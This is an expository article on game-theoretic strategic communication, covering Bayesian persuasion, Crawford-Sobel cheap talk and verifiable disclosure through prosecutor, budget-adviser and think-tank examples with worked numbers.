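# Commitment in Strategic Communication: Persuasion, Cheap Talk and Verifiable Disclosure

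## What commitment means when one party informs another

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies how an informed party, the sender, communicates with a party that has to act, the receiver, when their interests differ somewhat. For example, a drug company might report its trials to a regulator, or a lobbyist might brief a legislator. Much of the literature grew out of three models. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs, are not binding and cannot be verified. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, allowed the sender to commit, before learning anything, to a rule for producing messages that the receiver can see, which the earlier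 models had not allowed.

Economists usually illustrate the theory with courts, lobbying and advertising. The same questions now arise when AI systems report to people who cannot audit how the reports are produced.

### The sender-receiver game

The receiver needs to know some fact about the world, the state, and does not know it. She and the sender start from the same prior, a probability for each possible state. The sender sends a message, the receiver revises her prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule, and she takes whatever action is best for her at that posterior. Both players' payoffs depend on the action and may depend on the state. The sender cannot pay the receiver or threaten her, so he can move her action only by moving her belief. (By convention the sender is "he" and the receiver "she".)

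An information structure is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state; economists also call it an experiment or a signal. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by convention she then does what the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. His preferences are called state-independent because they depend only on what the judge does.

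One piece of arithmetic governs everything that follows. Suppose a laboratory test comes back positive for 80 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 24 guilty and 14 innocent ones test positive, while 6 guilty and 56 innocent ones test negative. The judge's posterior is 24/38, about 0.63, after a positive result and 6/62, about 0.10, after a negative one. Weight each posterior by how often it occurs:

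0.38 × 24/38 + 0.62 × 6/62 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30.

The average posterior, weighted by the probability of each message, equals the prior. This holds for any numbers, because the probability of a message times the posterior probability of guilt after it is the probability that the message and guilt occur together, and adding that up over all messages gives the prior probability of guilt. Little (2023) gives the intuition in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*. If the judge expected the prosecutor's speech to leave her more convinced on average, she should raise her prior before he speaks. The rule also holds when the prosecutor lies, provided the judge knows how often he does.

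So nobody can raise a Bayesian's belief on average, but the sender can choose how the possible beliefs are spread around that average. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that some information structure produces any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. This helps the prosecutor because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction at 0.5. A belief of 0.1 is no worse for him than a belief of 0.3, since she acquits at both.

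### Three parts of commitment

Commitment is the sender's ability to fix in advance an information structure that the receiver can observe and the sender cannot later change. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, point out that this combines separate requirements. The receiver must know exactly which information structure the sender chose, the sender must report every result, and the sender must be unable to invent or alter results. In the 2009 working paper that preceded their article, Kamenica and Gentzkow described the same idea using the courtroom oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth.

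Bayesian persuasion requires complete reporting and forbids faking. Verifiable disclosure also forbids faking but doesn't require complete reporting. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which a verifiable message is a set of states that includes the true one. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is innocent may say "innocent", or may say "innocent or guilty", which amounts to saying nothing, but he may not say "guilty".

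Cheap talk has none of these three elements of commitment. The receiver does not see the sender's rule in advance, as she would in persuasion (*Information Bargaining*, 2025), so she has to infer it from his incentives. In the classic models of both cheap talk and disclosure, the sender knows the state and the receiver knows that he does, so he has no investigation to keep secret and cannot stay partly ignorant.

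### The prosecutor under each regime

With cheap talk, the prosecutor gets no convictions. If some message led the judge to convict, he would send it about every defendant, guilty or not. It would then give her no information, so her posterior would stay at 0.3 and she would acquit. He would still get no convictions if she sometimes decided by tossing a coin. By the averaging rule, at least one message must leave her below 0.5 and certain to acquit, and the prosecutor would never send that message if another gave him even a small chance of a conviction. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) notes that zero convictions is the only equilibrium outcome. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium because the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The result depends on the prosecutor wanting a conviction whether or not the defendant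 is guilty. An adviser whose interests partly overlap with the receiver's can convey some information, though only in coarse categories.

Now suppose the prosecutor, still fully informed, has proof that he can show or withhold. If silence led to conviction, he would stay silent about every innocent defendant. Of every 100 defendants, the silent cases would then include all 70 who are innocent and at most 30 who are guilty, so the judge's posterior after silence could not exceed 0.3, and she would acquit. Silence therefore leads to acquittal, so he shows the proof whenever the defendant is guilty and wins 30 percent of his cases. This is the simplest example of unraveling, the reasoning by which receivers treat silence as bad news until everything is disclosed.

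With commitment, the prosecutor wins more convictions than he would by revealing the truth. He chooses an investigation, such as a forensic test, that indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and he must report the outcome. Out of 100 defendants, the test implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge's posterior after a report of guilt is exactly 0.5, so she convicts. The prosecutor therefore wins 60 percent of his cases, even though the judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent.

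The judge will convict after a report of guilt only if the false-positive rate is at most 3/7. If the rate is x, her posterior after such a report is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x), which falls below 0.5 when x exceeds 3/7. No other design would produce more convictions. The judge convicts only when her posterior is at least 0.5, and her posteriors must average to 0.3, so she can convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent of the time.

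The commitment prevents the prosecutor from misreporting the test result. The test comes back "innocent" for 40 of the 100 defendants, and each time he would prefer to report guilt. If he could, the judge would expect it, he would report "guilty" every time, and his reports would again carry no information.

| Per 100 defendants | Convictions | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
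|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Verifiable disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Commitment | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The last column shows the judge's payoff, which commitment does not raise. She gets 70 verdicts right whether the prosecutor is committed or she ignores him, because with commitment 30 wrongful convictions replace 30 wrongful acquittals. A stricter judge would not gain either. If she disliked wrongful convictions enough to require a posterior of 0.9 to convict, the prosecutor would order a more informative test and win a third of his cases (0.3/0.9). But at each conviction she would again be indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so the evidence would not raise her payoff.

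Sender commitment leaves the judge no better or worse off, but it helps the receiver in an example from Little. The receiver chooses a level of support between 0 and 1, and her best choice equals her posterior probability that the news is good. The sender puts weight b on her support and 1 − b on the accuracy of her choice. Without commitment, he can report honestly in equilibrium only if b is at most 1/2. With commitment, he reveals everything for any b below 1, because her average support equals the prior whatever he does and he can gain only by making her choice more accurate. Whether sender commitment helps the receiver therefore depends on the payoffs.

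The 30 percent figure also depends on the assumption that the prosecutor already knows the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a variant in which the sender chooses the test publicly, sees the result privately, and may then withhold it but not falsify it. The outcomes are the same as under full commitment. In the example, the prosecutor orders the 3/7 test in open court, the judge takes silence to mean that the test cleared the defendant, and convictions return to 60 percent. The sender therefore doesn't need to commit to reporting every result when the choice of test is public and nobody can fake the result. It is harder to do without the public choice of test. Arieli and Stewart find conditions under which the sender gets his full commitment payoff from secret tests, while Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find conditions under which secret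 additional tests keep him below it.

### Why the commitment payoff is a ceiling

A sender's commitment payoff is the most he can expect under full commitment, and no other way of communicating gives him more. The argument, from the 2009 working paper, is that a committed sender can imitate any equilibrium of any communication game, however elaborate the lying or the proof. He commits to a rule that recommends each action in each state as often as the receiver takes it in that equilibrium. The receiver will follow the recommendations. Her belief when she hears "convict" is an average of beliefs at which she was already convicting, and an action that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average. The committed sender can therefore do at least as well as an uncommitted one, and he may do better. The prosecutor can copy the outcome of disclosure by committing to a perfect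 test, and that of cheap talk by committing to an uninformative one.

This is an upper bound on the sender's average payoff before anyone knows the state. It does not limit the receiver's payoff. The bound also requires a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule and understands the sender's strategy, because a prosecutor could get a judge who took accusations at face value to convict every defendant.

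The prosecutor's highest payoff under commitment can be read from a graph of his value function, which gives the sender's best payoff at each posterior when the receiver responds optimally. Here the function is 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. Its concave envelope is the lowest concave function lying on or above it, shaped like a string stretched tightly over the graph. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays level. Its height at the prior is the commitment payoff, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This works because of the averaging rule. Any point on a straight stretch of the envelope is a weighted average of the two ends, and the sender reaches it by splitting the prior into the posteriors at those ends, here 0 (with probability 0.4) and 0.5 (with probability 0.6). If the envelope already touches the graph at the prior, as it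 would at 0.6, the prosecutor gains nothing by informing the judge.

### Whether anything enforces it

Kamenica and Gentzkow call the commitment assumption strong but list settings where they think it roughly holds. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. Schools fix grading policies, and a soft drink maker can run its taste test in public. For the prosecutor, they cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They admit that the fit is imperfect, because if an unexpected witness comes forward, the prosecutor has to report that too, even though he didn't choose to generate that evidence.

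Little's review for political scientists gives a careful version of the best-known complaint about the commitment assumption. Between 2012 and 2021, mentions of models with commitment on Google Scholar rose from almost none to nearly as many as costly signalling, a much older idea. Yet Little calls full commitment "a stretch" for most communication between individuals. In election campaigns, for example, nothing stops a candidate from exaggerating when exaggeration wins votes. Theorists have shown that repeated play or private costs of lying can sometimes reproduce the commitment outcome. Little replies that this may justify the assumption as a shortcut, but does not show that commitment is what makes real persuasion work.

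He accepts that the assumption suits a choice about a durable institution, such as the general guidance that a media owner gives to editors, and a commissioned study whose result the receiver will inevitably see. His larger challenge is that he cannot name a clean, widely applicable insight that these models have produced. He also notes how much their results depend on the sender's payoff curving the right way. If that payoff rises in a straight line with the receiver's belief, the string lies on the graph everywhere and commitment does not help the sender. The challenge seems fair as a comment on empirical work, but it is less damaging to the ceiling, which holds whether or not anyone can commit.

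In a laboratory, a computer can enforce the sender's rule by carrying it out. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) did this in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, using a close relative of the prosecutor game. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. The experimenters varied how tightly the published rule bound the sender and whether he could lie or only stay silent. Theory predicts that a sender who can lie conveys more information as commitment tightens, while one who can only stay silent conveys less. The discussion-paper version, with 384 subjects, reports changes in both predicted directions.

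The sizes of the effects, however, did not match the predictions. The researchers measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make from the sender's messages. Under full commitment, this correlation should have been 0.50 whether or not senders could lie. It was 0.77 when they could only withhold information and 0.34 when they could lie. The researchers attribute much of the gap to "commitment blind" senders, who chose the rule that would have suited them if they were not bound by it.

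## Cheap talk with a biased adviser

Unlike the prosecutor, an adviser who wants nearly the same thing as the receiver can convey some information by cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much. In the paper's standard example, the categories the adviser reports become coarser as his interests move away from the receiver's.

In that example, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender observes ω and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − ω)², so she wants the action to equal the state. The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so he wants the action to equal ω + b. Both of them know b, which is his bias. Suppose ω is the share of a budget that a department needs. The head of the department knows the figure and would always like 8 percentage points more, so b = 0.08. Because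 the receiver's loss is squared, her best action is always the average value of ω given what she has heard.

### Why the adviser cannot simply tell the truth

Suppose the receiver believed every report. When the department needed 0.50, its head would report 0.58 and get exactly what he wants. If she subtracted 0.08 from every report, he would report 0.66 instead, and he would exaggerate more each time she increased the correction.

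The same argument rules out any equilibrium that reveals every state, whatever language the sender and receiver use. In such an equilibrium, the receiver would choose a = ω. The sender could then send the message for state ω + b, get his ideal action and avoid a loss of b². This works for any positive bias, provided that ω + b is also a possible state.

The argument relies on the sender being able to exaggerate by small amounts. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, considers a state that can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and notes that full honesty is then an equilibrium if the bias is small enough, as it is at 0.08. If the department needs nothing and its head claims 1/4, he overshoots his ideal by 0.17, whereas honesty leaves him only 0.08 short. A lie of one step benefits the sender only if the step is smaller than 2b. This exception matters because Kamenica and Lin consider finite sets of states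 and actions more realistic than continuous ones. But with b = 0.08, full honesty is no longer an equilibrium on any evenly spaced scale with steps finer than 0.16, and most quantities that people report have finer scales than that.

### Where the intervals come from

Given any two actions that the receiver chooses in equilibrium, the sender prefers the one closer to ω + b, so he prefers the higher action when the state is above some cutoff and the lower one when it is below. Each action therefore corresponds to an interval of states, and the receiver learns from the sender's message only which interval the state is in.

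There can only be finitely many of these intervals. At the cut between two actions, the sender's ideal ω + b is halfway between them, so the cut is b below the halfway point. The lower action is an average of states below the cut, so it is at least b below the halfway point. The two actions are therefore at least 2b apart, which is 0.16 in the budget example. Wolitzky proves a similar bound for more general preferences.

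The sender's indifference at each cut also determines how long the intervals are. Let the interval just below a cut have length ℓ and the one just above it have length ℓ′. All states are equally likely, so the receiver picks the midpoint of whichever interval she hears. Her two possible actions are then ℓ/2 below the cut and ℓ′/2 above it, while the sender's ideal is b above it. He is indifferent when the two actions are equally far from his ideal:

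ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. Checking the sender's incentives at the boundaries between intervals is enough, because a sender anywhere else strictly prefers to name his own interval.

With N intervals, the lengths are ℓ₁, ℓ₁ + 4b, ℓ₁ + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have positive length, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. When that condition holds, the equation gives exactly one value of ℓ₁, and hence one set of cuts.

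The intervals widen upward because the sender is biased upward. A low claim goes against his interest, so the receiver can take it as fairly precise. He is tempted to make high claims falsely, so a high claim has to cover a wide range of states to remove that temptation. Suppose they tried to use equal halves, "below 0.5" and "above 0.5", and the receiver responded with actions 0.25 and 0.75. A department head who needed 0.45 would want 0.53, which is closer to 0.75, so he would claim to be in the upper half.

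The maximum number of intervals falls quickly as the bias grows. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) list seven at b = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. From b = 0.25 upward, the condition fails even for N = 2, so the adviser can convey nothing. Advice as detailed as ten intervals would require a bias below 1/180. Sobel (2007) notes in *Cheap Talk* that more bias lowers both sides' expected payoffs even when the number of intervals stays the same.

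### The example in numbers

At b = 0.08, the maximum is three intervals, because 2bN(N − 1) must be below 1 and is 0.96 for three intervals but 1.92 for four. The first interval has length 0.04/3, or about 0.013, and the others are 0.32 and 0.64 longer, so the cuts are near 0.013 and 0.347. At the upper cut, the sender's ideal action is 0.427, about 0.247 from both neighbouring actions, 0.180 and 0.673.

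Within an interval of length ℓ, the receiver's average squared error is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so her expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals, about 0.0263. The sender's expected loss is higher by b² = 0.0064, or about 0.0327 in total. The table compares these losses with those in the other equilibria at the same bias, and with the outcome when the sender can commit.

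| b = 0.08 | Cuts | Receiver's actions | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0897 |
| Two intervals | 0.34 | 0.17, 0.67 | 0.0272 | 0.0336 |
| Three intervals | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.007, 0.180, 0.673 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| Sender commitment | every state revealed | ω | 0 | 0.0064 |

The third interval adds little, because the sender uses the lowest message in only 1.3 percent of cases. Going from no information to two categories provides nearly all the benefit of talking.

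### The same adviser with commitment

Now let the department head commit to a reporting rule. He would choose to reveal everything.

The reason, as in Little's example, is that no reporting rule can move the receiver's average action, which stays at 0.5 although the sender would like it to be 0.58. His bias therefore adds b² to his loss whatever he does. The rest of his loss comes from the receiver's error, which hurts them both equally. Revealing every state removes that error.

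Commitment cuts his loss from 0.0327 to 0.0064, a fall of about four-fifths, and cuts hers from 0.0263 to zero. So the lack of commitment hurts both sides. The prosecutor used commitment to blur the evidence, and the judge got nothing out of it. The department head uses it to make honesty credible. He does need to be bound, because at almost every state he would still like to report 0.08 more, and if she believed him he would get exactly the action he wants. (On the coarse scale of quarters, where honesty is already an equilibrium, commitment would gain him nothing.)

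The receiver could also do better by committing to let this adviser make the decision. She would then lose at most 0.0064, about a quarter of her loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Babbling is always an equilibrium. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make his messages informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. The two-interval and three-interval equilibria also sustain themselves, because each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. A message's meaning in the model comes only from how the sender uses it and how the receiver responds.

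Crawford and Sobel proved that there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum. This holds for a much wider class of preferences than the quadratic one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

In applications, economists usually assume that the players reach the equilibrium with the most intervals, because before the sender learns the state, both sides expect to do better in it than in any other. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this reason compelling, because the sender speaks after he has learned the state, when his preference depends on what he knows. In the example, if the department needs 0.42, babbling gives its head exactly the 0.5 he wants,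 while the three-interval equilibrium gives him 0.673. He prefers babbling whenever the state lies between 0.26 and about 0.507, which is about a quarter of the time. The players would have to agree to use the most informative language before he learns the state, and the model has no such stage.

The standard tools for ruling out implausible equilibria do not help either. They only restrict what the receiver may believe after messages that go unused in equilibrium, and in cheap talk any equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use. Joseph Farrell proposed a stronger test in 1993, in which the receiver must take certain unused messages at face value, but in the uniform-quadratic example it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one. A more recent criterion, from *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), selects the more appealing equilibrium in some of Farrell's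 small examples but cannot single out the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Chen and colleagues propose a different condition, "no incentive to separate", which requires that a sender in the lowest state not wish he could prove it. The idea is that a sender with an upward bias should be believed when he reports the lowest state. At b = 0.08, the head of a department that needs nothing wants 0.08. If he could prove that it needs nothing, he would get 0, which misses his ideal by 0.08. Babbling gives him 0.5 and the two-interval equilibrium gives him 0.17, which misses by 0.09, so both fail the condition. The three-interval equilibrium gives him 0.007, which misses by 0.073, so it passes. Under a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic example meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

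Chen and colleagues support the condition by adding a little honesty to the model. In one version, the sender has a small chance of always telling the truth and the receiver has a small chance of always believing him. In another, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. They also require the sender to send higher messages in higher states, and the receiver to take higher actions after higher messages. As the added honesty shrinks to nothing, the equilibria that remain satisfy the condition. Wolitzky thought it unclear how much either the added honesty or the ordering requirement would achieve alone. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, derive strong results from the ordering requirement. Under a standard regularity condition, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves a single equilibrium, and players who keep adjusting to each other's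 behaviour converge to it.

These arguments add an assumption that the basic model leaves out, that words already have meanings when people start to use them. This seems reasonable for people who share a language. Experiments also count against babbling. In the laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, subjects conveyed less as their interests diverged, as predicted. But they often conveyed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, as did the language models that the researchers tested as senders. The choice between two and three intervals matters little here anyway, since it changes the receiver's loss by only 0.0009.

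### What the partition result requires

The derivation used the sender's bias, b, at every step. The receiver works out what "high" means from the cuts, which depend on b, so she has to know b. In Crawford and Sobel's model, everything except the state is common knowledge.

Suppose instead that she knows the size of the bias but not its direction, and thinks +0.08 and −0.08 equally likely. There is then an equilibrium with two messages, "high" and "low". A sender with an upward bias says "high" when the state is above 0.42, and one with a downward bias says it only when the state is above 0.58. Her best action is about 0.74 after "high" and 0.26 after "low". The messages no longer divide the states into separate intervals, because a state of 0.5 can produce either one, but they are still informative. Her loss is about 0.0240, slightly less than when she knows the direction, because the two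 possible biases partly offset each other.

The result also requires the sender's preferences to depend on the state. A cut exists because the department head wants a larger budget when his department needs more, so he prefers the lower action below some level of need and the higher action above it. If he wanted as much money as possible regardless of need, like the prosecutor, no cut would separate one state from another. Even a sender with commitment reveals everything here only because his ideal action rises fast enough with need. If it rose by less than half a point for each point of need, he would rather commit to revealing nothing.

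## Cheap talk when the sender wants the same thing in every state

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and he cannot get one through cheap talk. A salesperson on commission and a politician seeking votes are in much the same position, but *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that some senders of this kind can be credible. The prosecutor fails partly because the judge has only two verdicts to choose from. If the receiver has a third option, a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state can sometimes make himself believable by weakening the messages that serve him best.

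### A think tank and two reforms

In one example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad. The think tank knows which is good, while the lawmaker thinks each is equally likely to be. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if she passes reform 1 and 0 if she keeps the status quo. *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) gives the lawmaker payoffs that fit this example: 4 for passing the good reform, 0 for passing the bad one and 3 for keeping the status quo. She therefore passes a reform only if she is at least 3/4 sure that it is good, and at exactly 3/4 she is indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo. Without advice she keeps the status quo, and the think tank gets 0.

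If the lawmaker believed whatever the think tank told her, it would always recommend reform 2. To be credible, it has to make that recommendation less reliable. When reform 2 is good, it always recommends reform 2. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 with probability 2/3 and reform 2 with probability 1/3. The lawmaker then hears "reform 2" with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and her posterior that reform 2 is good is (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. At that belief she is indifferent between passing reform 2 and keeping the status quo, and she chooses each with probability 1/2, so the recommendation is worth 1 to the think tank. She hears "reform 1" only when reform 1 is good, so she passes it, which is also worth 1. The think tank has no reason to prefer either message, so this is an equilibrium.

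With commitment, the think tank can do better using the same messages. The lawmaker is still indifferent after "reform 2", but she can now pass it every time it is recommended, which gives the think tank an expected payoff of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. If she did this without commitment, the think tank would recommend reform 2 in every case and she would learn nothing.

| Prior of 1/2 | Response to "reform 2" | Think tank's payoff | Lawmaker's payoff |
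|---|---|---|---|
| No information | not applicable | 0 | 3 |
| Cheap talk | passes it half the time | 1 | 3.33 |
| Commitment | always passes it | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Full revelation | always passes it | 1.50 | 4 |

Full revelation is central to working out what cheap talk can achieve, even though it is not an equilibrium of cheap talk and a committed think tank would not choose it.

### Which payoffs the sender can reach

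A sender whose preferences don't depend on the state ranks the available messages the same way in every state. If one message gave him a higher payoff than another, he would never send the worse one. So every message he sends in equilibrium must give him the same payoff.

Lipnowski and Ravid turn this into an exact description of equilibrium outcomes. For each posterior, take the set of payoffs the sender could get from a receiver who responds optimally, including by randomizing when she is indifferent. If the posterior is the probability that reform 2 is good, the set contains only 0 at 1/2, while at 3/4 it contains every payoff from 0 to 2, each corresponding to a different probability with which the lawmaker randomizes. A distribution of posteriors and a sender payoff s form an equilibrium outcome exactly when the posteriors average to the prior and s belongs to the set at every one of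 them.

This condition is exact but hard to use for finding attainable payoffs, and Lipnowski and Ravid's main theorem gives a simpler one. An information structure secures a payoff s if every message gives the sender at least s when the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. A payoff is securable if some information structure secures it. The theorem is that a payoff at least as high as the sender's best payoff without information is attainable in equilibrium exactly when it is securable.

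Full revelation secures 1 for the think tank, because its worse message, "reform 1", gives it a payoff of 1. It cannot secure more, because every posterior would then have to be at least 3/4, but the posteriors must average to 1/2. For the same reason, the prosecutor cannot secure more than 0.

The structure that secures a payoff s need not be an equilibrium itself, since some of its messages may give the sender more than s. The proof replaces each such message with a less informative one, whose posterior lies on the straight line between the original posterior and the prior. The sender's best payoff is above s at the original posterior and no higher than s at the prior. The payoff cannot jump over s between them, because wherever the receiver switches from one action to another she is indifferent, and by randomizing she can produce any payoff in between. So s is possible at some posterior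 on the line, and the new message induces that posterior. Every message now gives the sender s, and the posteriors still surround the prior, so some set of probabilities makes them average to it.

In the example, this moves the posterior after "reform 2" from 1 to 3/4. The general construction stops at the suitable posterior nearest the prior, so it would also move the posterior after "reform 1" from 0 to 1/4, where the lawmaker is still willing to pass reform 1. The think tank again gets 1, but the lawmaker now gets only 3, no more than without advice. This second equilibrium is also much more fragile.

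Blurring can only lower the sender's payoff from a favourable message, and it does not help with a message that gives him less than s. His best cheap-talk payoff therefore depends on how high he can make the payoff from his worst message.

### Flat segments and sloping ones

Securability can be shown on a graph, much as the stretched string showed the prosecutor's commitment payoff. The think tank's value function is 1 for posteriors up to 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upward. A function is quasiconcave if, between any two points, it never falls below the lower of their two values, so its graph has no dips. The quasiconcave envelope is the lowest such function on or above the value function, and Lipnowski and Ravid prove that its height at the prior is the sender's best cheap-talk payoff. Here the envelope fills in the dip, so it is 1 for posteriors below 3/4 and 2 from 3/4 upward.

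Both envelopes come from joining points on the graph. A committed sender can join them with sloping lines, because he can bind himself to send a message that gives him a lower payoff than another. Without commitment, all the messages he sends must give him the same payoff, so he can use only flat lines. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky give a short formula for the two-state case in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*. The most the sender can get without commitment is the smaller of two numbers, the highest value at or to the left of the prior and the highest value at or to the right of it. The think tank therefore gets 1, the smaller of 1 and 2, and the prosecutor gets 0, the smaller of 0 and 1.

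The value of commitment is the gap between the concave and the quasiconcave envelopes. For a prior μ below 3/4, the concave envelope has height 1 + (4/3)μ and the quasiconcave one has height 1. The gap is 2/3 at a prior of 1/2 and approaches 1 as the prior approaches 3/4. With finitely many states and actions, commitment is worth something at almost every prior unless cheap talk already gives the sender his best feasible payoff. (A sender whose promises hold only some of the time falls between the two envelopes.)

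The sender does not always need to randomize. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a broker earns a fee on every trade and knows how much of an asset an investor should hold. Suppose the ideal holding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the investor now holds 0.5. If the broker tells her only whether the ideal is above or below 0.5, she expects it to be 0.75 or 0.25. With a fee of φ per unit, she buys or sells 0.25 − φ. The broker earns the same either way, so he has no reason to mislead her, and no other equilibrium is better for either of them. He earns most at a fee of 0.125, but she would always prefer a lower fee because a higher one does not improve his advice.

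Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showed in 2010 that a sender can always find messages between which he is indifferent when the state has several dimensions and the receiver's action is her estimate of it. With two dimensions, the sender can divide the space of states with a line and report only which side the state is on. If he prefers the estimate that one side produces, he can rotate the line. After half a turn the two sides have changed places and his preference has reversed, so at some angle in between he is indifferent and can report the side truthfully.

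### When the receiver is slightly unsure what the sender wants

All these equilibria require the sender to be exactly indifferent, and the receiver can keep him indifferent only if she knows his preferences. Suppose instead that the think tank's payoff from reform 2 is 2 plus a small private amount, equally likely to be anything from −0.01 to 0.01 and unrelated to which reform is good. If the lawmaker still tosses a fair coin after "reform 2", a think tank with a positive private amount will always recommend reform 2, and one with a negative amount will always recommend reform 1. Changing the coin's odds doesn't help, because at any odds the think tank is indifferent only if its private amount takes one exact value, which has probability zero. The recommendation now depends only on the think tank's tastes, so the lawmaker learns nothing about the reforms and keeps the status quo.

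*Robust Communication* (Barton 2025) proves this for any game with finitely many actions by adapting an earlier theorem about Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model. When the sender's tastes are independent of the state and continuously distributed, however narrowly, no equilibrium is persuasive, meaning that the receiver takes only actions she would have been willing to take at her prior. *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin) reaches a related conclusion for senders who care about the state. With several dimensions and a large conflict of interest, informative equilibria depend on knife-edge assumptions.

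The result is surprising because small private tastes are usually harmless in game theory. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that in most finite games they can replace deliberate randomizing. Each player follows his own small preference, and his choices look random to the others. Barton explains that this fails here because the think tank cares how often it sends each message, but not in which cases. It would do just as well by recommending reform 2 in a random two-thirds of cases, and a taste unrelated to the state gives it no reason to choose the informative pattern instead.

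How much this matters in practice depends on whether senders act on very small gains. In the example, a think tank would lose at most 0.005 by ignoring its private taste and keeping to the old strategy. If a gain that small can destroy the equilibrium, a similarly small concern for the truth might restore it.

### When the sender cares slightly about the state

Suppose the think tank still has its private amounts but also gains an extra 0.02 from reform 2 when reform 2 is the good one. The lawmaker now passes reform 2 with probability 0.499 after a recommendation for it. When reform 1 is good, only think tanks with private amounts in the top third recommend reform 2, so the probability of that recommendation is 1/3, as before. When reform 2 is good, the extra 0.02 outweighs every private amount, so every think tank recommends it. After that recommendation, the lawmaker's posterior probability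 that reform 2 is good is again 3/4. The randomness in the recommendation now comes from the private amounts, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The equilibrium survives because the think tank's concern for the truth is large relative to the spread of its private tastes. If those tastes vary by up to 0.01 either way, the extra payoff it gets from a reform when that reform is good must be at least about 0.013. If it instead gained a little more from reform 2 when that reform was bad, it would recommend reform 2 more often in the wrong cases, and the equilibrium would collapse.

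Steg and colleagues study a sender whose preferences depend slightly on the state, with no uncertainty on the receiver's side. They count an equilibrium as robust if, arbitrarily close to the original preferences, there is a region of preferences under which an equilibrium close to it exists. They prove that the sender's best cheap-talk payoff is always robust when there are two states, though many lower payoffs are not. In the original example, cheap talk can give the think tank any payoff from 0 to 1, but only 0 and 1 are robust.

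They explain this by counting indifference conditions. The number of actions that are optimal for the receiver after at least one message must exceed the number of these conditions by at least two. The lawmaker has three such actions, which is enough for one condition but not for two. The equilibrium in which the message "reform 1" proves that reform 1 is good has one condition, because the think tank must be indifferent only when reform 1 is good. When reform 2 is good, it always recommends reform 2 and may strictly prefer to. A payoff strictly between 0 and 1 requires posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4, so the think tank sends both messages in both states and must be indifferent in both. The equilibrium with these posteriors therefore does not meet the requirement, although it also gives the think tank a payoff of 1.

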